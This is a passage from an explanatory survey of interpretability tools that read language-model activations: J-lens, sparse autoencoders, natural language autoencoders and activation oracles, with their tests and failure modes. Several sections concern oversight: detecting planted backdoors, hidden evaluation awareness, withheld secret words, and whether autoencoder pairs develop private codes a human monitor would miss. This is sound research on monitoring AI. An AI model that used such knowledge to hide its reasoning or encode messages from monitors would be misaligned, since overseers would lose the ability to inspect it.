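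Including effects on later tokens in J also matters. At "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model has retrieved basketball, but "basketball" only becomes a likely next word a little further on. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage comes from later tokens. However, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects J averages are concentrated on nearby tokens and on relatively few positions.

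Multiplying W_U by J gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The J-lens ranks tokens by how far the activation extends along each direction, computed with the same multiply-and-add step a probe uses. This makes the J-lens something like a set of probes, one for each token, built without labels. On the spider prompt in Gemma, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed the word at all.

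A single prompt is weak evidence, so Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with a known hidden step, a concept that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The sets covered factual questions, word associations, translation, arithmetic, rhyming and misspelled words. For each lens, they measured how high the hidden step ranked at its best layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on factual questions and associations and large on the others. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on the association and rhyming prompts because it forecasts the next token, which in those prompts was a full stop or a new line.

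### Hidden arithmetic and citrus fruit

In the clearest example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly with 49. The natural method is to compute 21, then 42, then 49. None of these numbers ranked highly in the first third of the model. All three then rose together until their ranks diverged about 71% of the way through. The number 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 reached it about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers.

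The order in which the three numbers reached the top of the list is harder to explain by chance than their mere presence in it. All three rose together at first, so finding 42 somewhere in the list does not show that the model has already computed it. Separate experiments that changed the activations found that the depths where the numbers reached the top also mattered for the answer.

Another experiment tested whether the lens can detect a concept unrelated to the text the model is writing. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near it. Other layers gave "fruit", "thinking", "focused" and "imagery". In the last few layers the list switched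 to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

"Orange" appears in neither the instruction nor the sentence, but the instruction mentions citrus fruits, so the words in the reading might merely echo it. The researchers ran many such trials. Without an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared, so the copied sentence was not the source. The concept still appeared in some trials when they told the model to ignore it, and merely mentioning it could make it appear almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. The reading therefore shows that citrus fruit was active in the model, but it is weak evidence that the model was deliberately concentrating on it.

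In a variant with arithmetic, the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. "Nine" appeared near the top of the list in later layers, and "seven" in layers after that. Neither number appears in the prompt, so the model must have calculated them while it wrote about the painting, rather than simply repeating words it had been given.

### J-space

A ranked list has a lot of repetition because related words have similar directions. Suppose activations have three entries and the directions are (1, 0, 0) for "grief", (0.8, 0.6, 0) for "sadness" and (0, 0, 1) for "letter". The activation (2, 0, 1) scores 2 for "grief", 1.6 for "sadness" and 1 for "letter", so the top two words are "grief" and "sadness". But the activation is exactly twice the "grief" direction plus the "letter" direction. "Sadness" scores highly only because its direction overlaps with that of "grief".

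Sparse decomposition approximates an activation as closely as possible using a small number of J-lens directions, each with a positive weight. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of all points that such a combination can produce exactly, usually with no more than 25 directions. The part of an activation in J-space is the closest of these points, and the remainder lies outside J-space. The number of directions must be limited because otherwise they could together reproduce any activation.

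They chose 25 by adding directions until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median stopping point was about 25. These directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the top 25 at any one point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole set of 80 appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not reached yet. The model was evidently representing the category, which the lens displayed as many individual animal names.

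J-space holds only a small part of an activation. It never explained more than 10% of the variance (how much activations differ from one another) beyond what the same number of random directions could explain. Most of the variation lies in other things, such as grammar and bookkeeping. *J-Space* warns against reading the figure as 10% of the dimensions or 10% of the information. Despite its small share of the variance, J-space can affect the model's answers. Swapping one J-lens direction for another often changes the answer to a question with a hidden step.

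Every layer has a J-space, but its contents make sense only in some layers, which in Sonnet 4.5 run from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mistakenly describes J-space as the range of layers in which the J-lens works best.

Gurnee and colleagues compare those middle layers to a global workspace. In global workspace theory, separate specialised systems do most of the brain's processing, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small store that all those systems can read. J-space is also small, and many parts of the model read from it and write to it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but note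 that the model largely lacks the self-sustaining activity of the brain's workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that the results do not show whether Claude feels anything.

### How a word list can mislead

The lens can show a concept's full name only if that name is a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. The problem is worse for longer words. "Photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot", if at all.

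Many single tokens are also ambiguous. "Black" could be the start of "black hole" or "black coffee", and "orange" could be a fruit or a colour. In the citrus experiment, "lemon" and "fruit" showed that "orange" meant the fruit, so it helps to read the neighbouring words before interpreting a token. Even when the meaning of each word is clear, the list doesn't show how the words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a statement that spiders have eight legs or from a question about whether they do.

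The model may be using a concept that is missing from the list, so a blank reading is poor evidence that the concept is absent. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readings. When they asked which part of speech came next, adjective-related words appeared among the top ten at three points in the same passage. The model needed the part of speech both times, but the lens showed it only when the model had to name it.

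In roughly the first third of the model, the lists are mostly noise. The early layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or a single averaged matrix may be too crude to span so many layers. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell which. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another model, Minerva-7B, on prompts where the model held back something it knew. In the early layers, the withheld knowledge showed up only with the J-lens on six prompts and only with the logit lens on four, a difference that looks like chance. In the middle layers, the counts were four and zero. That fits the Anthropic results, but a split that lopsided would still occur about one time in eight if the two lenses were equally good.

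False positives are harder to deal with, because a reading contains so many words. Anthropic's researchers usually read 25 layers. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the top ten words at every token and layer come to 250,000 entries. If one entry in 10,000 happens to be an alarming word, an investigator who searches for alarming words will find 25 of them in a harmless prompt. Petrowitsch and colleagues used lenses to study what further training had changed in a model, and found that the J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A word that appears in several layers is therefore not always better supported than a word that appears in one. It is safer to compare the list with lists from similar prompts that lack the suspected concept.

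Choosing the words in advance avoids this search, but the result then depends on which words are chosen. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), scores based on Anthropic's word list had a median AUROC of 0.531, where 0.5 is chance, while a longer list reached 0.717 with the same lens.

### Replications outside Anthropic

Nanda saw a draft of the Anthropic paper, so he and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, could test its method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight Chinese model, in time for his review. They built their lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000.

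The detailed results were mixed. The lens recovered hidden steps in the translation and misspelling tasks. It scored poorly on associations, but Nanda counts that as a success because the test accepted only one answer and related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones. Instructions to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect. The rhyming and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda suggests that the team may have made a mistake or that Qwen may be worse at these tasks, and both explanations are plausible. For now, the evidence that numbers appear in order comes mainly from Claude models.

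He still finds the main claims persuasive. He thinks there is overwhelming evidence that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the J-lens is a useful but imperfect way to read it. He expects the lens to miss important concepts and produce many false positives. He advises using it early in an investigation to suggest hypotheses, then testing them by other means.

Part of the lens's appeal is that it takes little compute. Building it requires one backward pass (a calculation of how an output depends on everything before it) for each entry of the activation and each prompt. With 4,096 entries, 1,000 prompts require about 4.1 million backward passes, while 10 prompts require about 41,000. Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough to beat the other lenses. Nanda's team built a lens for Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model, from four prompts. This took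 about an hour on eight H200 chips, and the lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it thoroughly. Each reading then needs one matrix multiplication per layer. Anyone can try a finished lens for Qwen in a browser through Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*.

Qwen's vocabulary has many Chinese tokens, some of which hold a whole phrase. Four of these, which mean roughly "what does it mean", "what meaning" or "this sentence", kept appearing when the text was ambiguous, a pattern that would have been hard to see in an English vocabulary. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, they came up first, and "song" or "poem" followed shortly after. They also appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and gibberish, but much less often on Wikipedia articles.

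Nanda interprets the tokens as a sign that Qwen had detected the ambiguity and was working out what kind of text it was processing. If so, they describe an operation the model is carrying out, whereas most lens readings show only the contents it is working on. Steering against the four tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise puns and wordplay, which supports this interpretation. However, removing them had little effect, and Nanda calls the finding preliminary. Models with English vocabularies may well do the same thing but lack a token that would reveal it.

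One attempted replication failed. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post by a self-described beginner, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two small models from 2019. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger. But the main test measured how well each lens recovered the model's next token, and Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at this. The post did not test how well the lenses recover hidden steps. Its second measure, predicting the next five tokens, is closer to what the J-lens is for, and the J-lens did worse there too. The J-lens may not work on models that small.

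The post also reports that the J-lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers after the author deleted all but the largest 1% of the numbers in J. But its top words were commas, spaces and other common tokens, which score well on any text. People who build a lens can catch this problem by reading its lists as well as its scores.

### Better matrices and longer concepts

Some follow-up work keeps one matrix per layer and tries to remove noise from it. The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and gives little or negative weight to clusters whose word lists make no sense. It sets these weights using questions with known hidden steps, so unlike the J-lens it needs some labelled data. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested it on models with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. They took the directions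 in which training had changed the model's weights most and translated them into words. In all 12 settings, the J++-lens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did. Its advantage was less consistent when they used differences between activations instead of these weight directions.

A cleaner matrix would still favour some concepts over others. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the J-lens is biased towards directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across contexts. A concept that the model uses differently each time tends to average out.

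Gurnee and colleagues tried a template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words, however many tokens they have. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stopped just before the word would naturally come. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of those passages, subtracted the average for all words, and corrected for covariance, as in the full version of difference in means. On questions with a hidden step, the J-lens got much worse as the name of the hidden concept went from one token to four, while the template lens stayed about the same. But the template lens is built from activations where the model is about to say the word, so, like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer early. It also can't show words that aren't on its list.

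*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, which is not limited to a fixed list of words. One of the paper's prompts asks Llama-3.1-8B for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate step is "black hole". The J-lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens gives the model the prompt along with high-ranking tokens such as "black" and has it complete each token into a phrase. It then inserts each phrase into a fixed text, records the resulting activations, and checks how well they match the original activation.

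Across 2,400 prompts and five models, Concept Lens placed the hidden phrase in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from a related method, the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the candidates, success rose to between 80% and 99%, so the main weakness is in proposing the phrase. The proposals also draw on the prompt, so a sensible phrase may come from the text alone, and the matching step is needed to establish that the activation contains it.

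The phrases Concept Lens finds can be much easier to interpret than single words. In one example, the model answered two puzzles by saying that Noor was the youngest, although one of the puzzles contradicted itself. Concept Lens found "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one. The model had apparently detected the contradiction without mentioning it.

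The oracle lens, also from Gurnee and colleagues, uses one model trained to propose phrases for an activation and another trained to turn phrases back into directions. When a user of Claude Haiku 4.5 described a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the oracle lens produced "this dosage be toxic" before the model began its reply. Its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average, but this was measured after a rescaling, so it is hard to compare with the 10% for J-space. The oracle lens also takes far more compute than the J-lens because it requires training two more models.

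## Reading activations as features or as sentences

Probes and word lists can only detect concepts that were fixed in advance. To avoid this limit, some researchers learn a dictionary of directions from the activations themselves, and others train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. A dictionary takes little compute to apply, but its entries need labels, which are easy to get wrong. The sentences can be read without labeling, although many of their details are false.

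### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, supplied the features for some of Tillman and Mossing's probes. It learns its dictionary without labels, by compressing activations and rebuilding them. Given an activation h, it computes a list of feature strengths f, then adds up the feature directions in those proportions to get a reconstruction ĥ:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

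ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be completely off. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and there are usually many more columns than the activation has entries. If the SAE could use all of them at once, it could rebuild almost anything without finding any structure. The training objective therefore includes a penalty on the total strength:

loss = average of [ |h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f) ]

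A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Some versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of features, such as 50, to be active at once.

The penalty also affects which features the SAE learns. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for French things, (0, 1) stands for cooking, and a passage about French cooking has the activation (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild this activation exactly from 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a penalty of 7λ. If it also has a direction (0.6, 0.8) for French cooking, it can use 5 of that direction instead, for a penalty of 5λ. If French cooking is common in the training text, the SAE will tend to learn the combined direction, even if the model only uses the two separate ones. The cooking feature then stays off for French recipes, and anyone who uses it to detect cooking will miss them.

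### How a feature gets its name

The loss doesn't require a feature to make sense to a person. Researchers name features after training by running the SAE over a large body of text, collecting the passages on which a feature is strongest, and having a person or a language model write down what those passages have in common. To test the label, they have another model use it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new text.

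Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can pass this test and still be wrong, because the test can't distinguish what a feature represents from a confound. For example, if the passages that activate a feature most strongly are all apologies from customer-service staff, the labels "apology" and "customer service" will predict its activation about equally well. To separate them, a researcher needs apologies between friends and customer-service messages without apologies.

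The passages that activate a neuron most strongly may also be unrepresentative. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other responses looked unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat". The labelling tool had used only the text before each response, so it missed what the neuron was helping to predict.

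*VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ties an SAE's directions to the model's own vocabulary to reduce the need to name them. This presumably brings back some of the limits of a word list.

### What SAEs are still used for

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts it hadn't been trained on. A probe using only one SAE feature did much worse. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Tillman and Mossing's SAE probes had also done poorly on some unfamiliar data. After getting its results, the DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority.

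An SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the activation, and a probe trained on SAE features can't use what is missing. The DeepMind results are a good reason to train an ordinary probe when the concept is known and labelled examples exist. They are much less informative about searching for concepts nobody has thought of, which is Anthropic's main use for SAEs.

In June 2026, Anthropic described its usual procedure. Researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves in a worrying way, look for the important features active in them, and then use those features as probes on other transcripts or to trace how the behaviour arose. The main difficulty is the number of feature readings. If 50 features are active at each token, a 300-token reply produces 15,000 readings, many of which concern grammar or word choice.

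Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, working with Anthropic, tried averaging the activations over a whole message before training the SAE, which would cut those 15,000 readings to about 50. In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 95 instead of 88 when asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. An ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the SAE trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the averaged features to be the more complete description of a message 77% of the time. But it could pick the right message out of ten only 74% of the time from the averaged features, against 95% from the ordinary ones. Averaging seems to make the general character of a message easier to see but lose its details.

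### Whether single neurons are readable already

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers may not need a learned dictionary. The argument concerns neurons, the units that make up an MLP. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with one stored direction and, depending on how closely they match, adds another direction to the residual stream. Early studies found that most neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and the standard explanation was superposition. SAEs became popular as a way to separate the mixed concepts.

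Cammarata now thinks this evidence was misread. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable.

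According to the essay, many of the apparent mixtures arise because a neuron starts by detecting one thing and expands to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who looked at the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated things.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% probably overstates how much has changed, because the two figures come from different models, tools and standards. Cammarata says the percentages depend on how many weak responses an auditor counts and on what qualifies as one job. The essay is a self-described working hypothesis, and a companion paper is to give more detail on larger models.

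Even if the figures hold up, they don't show that superposition is absent. A large model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions the neurons write must overlap there, however clear each neuron's function is. Nor are neurons that respond to unrelated things good proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an earlier post, lists several ways a neuron can respond like this without superposition. Cammarata's results are most useful for studying what a particular MLP computes. A researcher who has only a recording of the residual stream still needs a way to separate the overlapping directions in it.

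### Describing an activation in sentences

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, replaces the learned dictionary with English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models and several open ones. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model being studied.

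The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers replace the placeholder's list of numbers with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.

The reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the original activation came from. It processes the text inside a fixed prompt, and a learned matrix and constant vector convert its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. The text is its only source of information about the particular activation it is reconstructing.

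Training tries to make the guess as close as possible to the original:

loss = average of |h − AR(z)|²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description and AR is the reconstructor. To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − mean activation|²)

If always guessing the mean activation gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

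Training can't start from plain copies of the language model, because the model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token, so the verbalizer would write nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They train the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the answer. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

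Reinforcement learning then improves on Claude's guesses. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions and the reconstructor converts each one back into an activation. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, the update makes the first more likely and the last less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. By the end, the FVE reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

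In one of the paper's examples, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before Opus wrote any of the second line, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Opus then ended the line with "rabbit". Editing the description to mention a mouse, then steering Opus with the resulting change in the reconstruction, changed the rhyme about half the time.

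NLAs take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation at one layer of a 1,000-token passage means generating about 500,000 tokens. Investigators usually have to pick a few positions to describe.

### How Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions

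Nobody knows everything an activation encodes, so the researchers built five tests around information they expected to be there, such as a user's occupation that the conversation made clear. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The paper notes that a language model with access to the full text would probably score highly on all five tests. The results therefore show that the descriptions became more informative, but not that they contain anything a reader of the conversation couldn't work out.

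Another worry was that the verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code, in which the choice or order of words carried information that a human reader would miss. If so, rewording a description should make the reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found the same for a released NLA on Qwen2.5-7B. Having another model reword a description harmed the reconstruction only 2.1% as much as replacing it with the description of a different activation.

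Private codes are still possible. Some of Anthropic's early runs without a warm start drifted into garbled text even as the FVE rose. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. Most of that dependence disappeared when Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, so the false wording had worked as a code only within the original pair. Anyone who trains a new NLA should therefore repeat the rewording test.

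Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the descriptions with the SAE features active on the same text and found strong agreement. This comparison is useful because an SAE has much less capacity to invent things than a language model does. But SAE features tend to be broad and the descriptions are often specific, so a feature for Korean history can support a description's theme but can't confirm that the text mentions a particular king.

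### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain false details, which researchers call confabulation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the description in the couplet example quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another description named the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, a source the passage did not mention by that name.

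These errors are more common in claims about specifics than in claims about themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check each against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post from the MATS research programme, reports that for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were supported, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the subject of the text.

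The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim from the final one. The more often a claim recurred, the more likely it was to be true. But neighbouring activations share much of their content and go through the same verbalizer, so ten repetitions are much weaker evidence than ten independent observations. A mistake the verbalizer tends to make on a given subject could recur too.

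All of this concerns claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. There is no such check for claims about the model's reasoning, such as "the model suspects a trap". It seems reasonable to trust broad, repeated claims of this kind more than specific, isolated ones, but nobody has measured how often either is true.

### Why a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description

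Šekrst and Geld argue that the training objective rewards a description for identifying an activation, which is different from describing it correctly. A false description can still identify an activation, much as "the man with the martini" can pick out the right guest at a party even if he is drinking water.

Denamganaï measured the difference on 40 conversations. He passed each NLA description through the reconstructor and compared the result with the actual activation. The right description came closer than the description of another conversation in all 320 comparisons. He then had a language model change a single claim in each description, keeping nearly all the wording. The original came closer than the altered version only 60.2% of the time, and the margin of error included the 50% expected by chance.

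This is because one false claim changes the reconstruction by much less than the existing error. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, when it was already about 22 degrees from the real activation. The 60.2% may slightly understate the NLA's performance, because Denamganaï treated the NLA's original descriptions as true. Where an original claim was already false, there was no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor it over another false one.

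Dingeto reversed 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It clearly did for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, since a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But Dingeto also found that probes recovered specific facts from the activations much less well than the general topic, so many of the details may not be there. The warm start teaches the verbalizer to include quotations and examples, so it probably fills in missing details with plausible ones.

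*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a post describing one person's experiments, seems to contradict this. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. The results may be compatible, because Dingeto changed one claim at a time and the post's experiment changed all the specifics at once. Replacing "Bing Maps" and "Redmond" with "Stripe Payment" and "Austin" also removes most of the evidence that a passage is about Microsoft, whereas a wrong name from the right field can still help identify the topic.

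The post also describes an attempt to fix this by adding a reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that appeared in the text. This share rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE stayed about the same. Unfortunately, the same reward would penalise the readings an investigator often wants most, those that correctly name something the model had worked out but the text didn't contain, such as Mars in the question whose answer was "red".

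### Reading the activation or guessing from context

A verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may recover a little of the nearby text from an activation (researchers call this text inversion) and guess the rest. A person who knew only the first line of the couplet might well guess "rabbit". To show that a verbalizer does more than this, researchers need cases in which the answer can't be guessed from the text.

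*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows that many earlier tests did not meet this standard. The paper compared verbalizers with models that received only the original text, and on some tasks the activations gave no apparent advantage. A high score on such a task is not evidence that the verbalizer read anything the text didn't already reveal.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's guesses in the warm start. In the first experiment, every guess ended by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, because it took up space without helping the reconstruction. In the second, an NLA started from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. It reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of an NLA with a normal start, but only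 0.7% of its claims were true. Even in the normal NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

The false guesses still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. That part matters most for reconstruction, which makes the result less surprising. The experiment also used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a fifth of the usual data. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, but far more of its claims were true, so a developer can't use FVE to decide which of two NLAs produces true claims more often.

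*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that NLAs can read something beyond the text. It used models trained to play Taboo, in which a model gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of the Taboo model and had an NLA describe the difference. For most of the Taboo models, the description revealed the secret word. Subtraction removes much of what the two models have in common, including their representation of the prompt, so the NLA is unlikely to have guessed the word from context.

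### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a question about an activation instead of describing it freely. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by giving copies of a model further training. An oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

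h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can take activations from different layers, or even differences between activations, without adjustment.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to give the words just before or after the activations. They then tested whether the oracles could find information that was in neither the prompt nor their own training. In one test, they taught a model facts about 100 fictional people and took its activations on a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva". When asked for a fact such as her favourite food, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached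 35%. On Taboo models, an oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. These scores are low, but the oracles couldn't have reached them through text inversion alone.

Oracles have done worse on tasks closer to real safety work. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracle for Qwen3-32B and classed about half of its answers to open questions as vague. When they asked it to predict the answers to arithmetic problems before the model wrote them, the oracle gave 10 and 12 for every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369.

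One test compared the oracle's answers for identical phrases in two situations. Qwen worked on some complete problems and some that left out a necessary fact, and the researchers picked out neutral phrases that appeared in both, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. Either the activations at those words didn't contain the information, or the oracle couldn't read it.

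Oracles can also answer from their own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked whether Qwen was hiding information about topics censored in China, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when they gave it no activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the work, recommends testing the oracle without activations in every future evaluation. But the oracle also detected weak steering before any change was visible in the model's text, so at least some of its answers depended on the activations.

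In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to training questions that were often about details the activations probably didn't contain, which trained the oracle to guess. They wrote new questions about what a model would do next in its reasoning, choosing ones where the preceding text did not reveal the answer. They also gave the oracle activations from five layers instead of one. Their oracle was more specific and hallucinated less, though still frequently.

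They also found that guesses can be filtered out simply by asking the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight agree. On Taboo models, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. The filter kept an answer in only 19.4% of cases, but 94.3% of those were right. It discards more than half of the correct answers, which may be worthwhile if a false lead would waste days of an investigator's work.

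### Leading questions

The wording of a question can change an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording changed their scores by about 10% in either direction. They asked why the assistant had given a certain answer, and also whether it had done so out of ethical concern. The second wording supplies an explanation that the oracle can simply accept. Bauer and colleagues found the opposite bias in oracles built on Qwen, which often said "No" whatever the question. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time, but the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. The probabilities are therefore a better measure than the answer itself for such questions.

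An NLA isn't asked a question, so a concept in its description can't have come from one. A mention of the concept can therefore be much stronger evidence than an oracle's yes to a direct question, even if the NLA misses the concept more often. As an invented example, suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model represents a user as Russian. If an oracle would answer yes 80% of the time when this is true and 30% of the time when it is false, a yes raises the probability to only about 12%. If an NLA would mention Russian 20% of the time when it is true and 0.5% of the time when it is false, a mention raises the probability to about 68%.

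As with word lists, the advantage shrinks if the investigator searches hundreds of descriptions for an alarming phrase. The absence of a concept is again weak evidence, since with the same numbers, the absence of "Russian" lowers the probability only from 5% to about 4%.

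## Checking that a reading tracks the concept and not the wording

A probe can classify texts correctly by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. Suppose a researcher has 500 deceptive texts and 500 honest ones, and someone is under pressure in 475 of the deceptive texts but only 25 of the honest ones. A probe that detects only pressure would classify 475 texts correctly in each group, so it would be 95% accurate without responding to deception.

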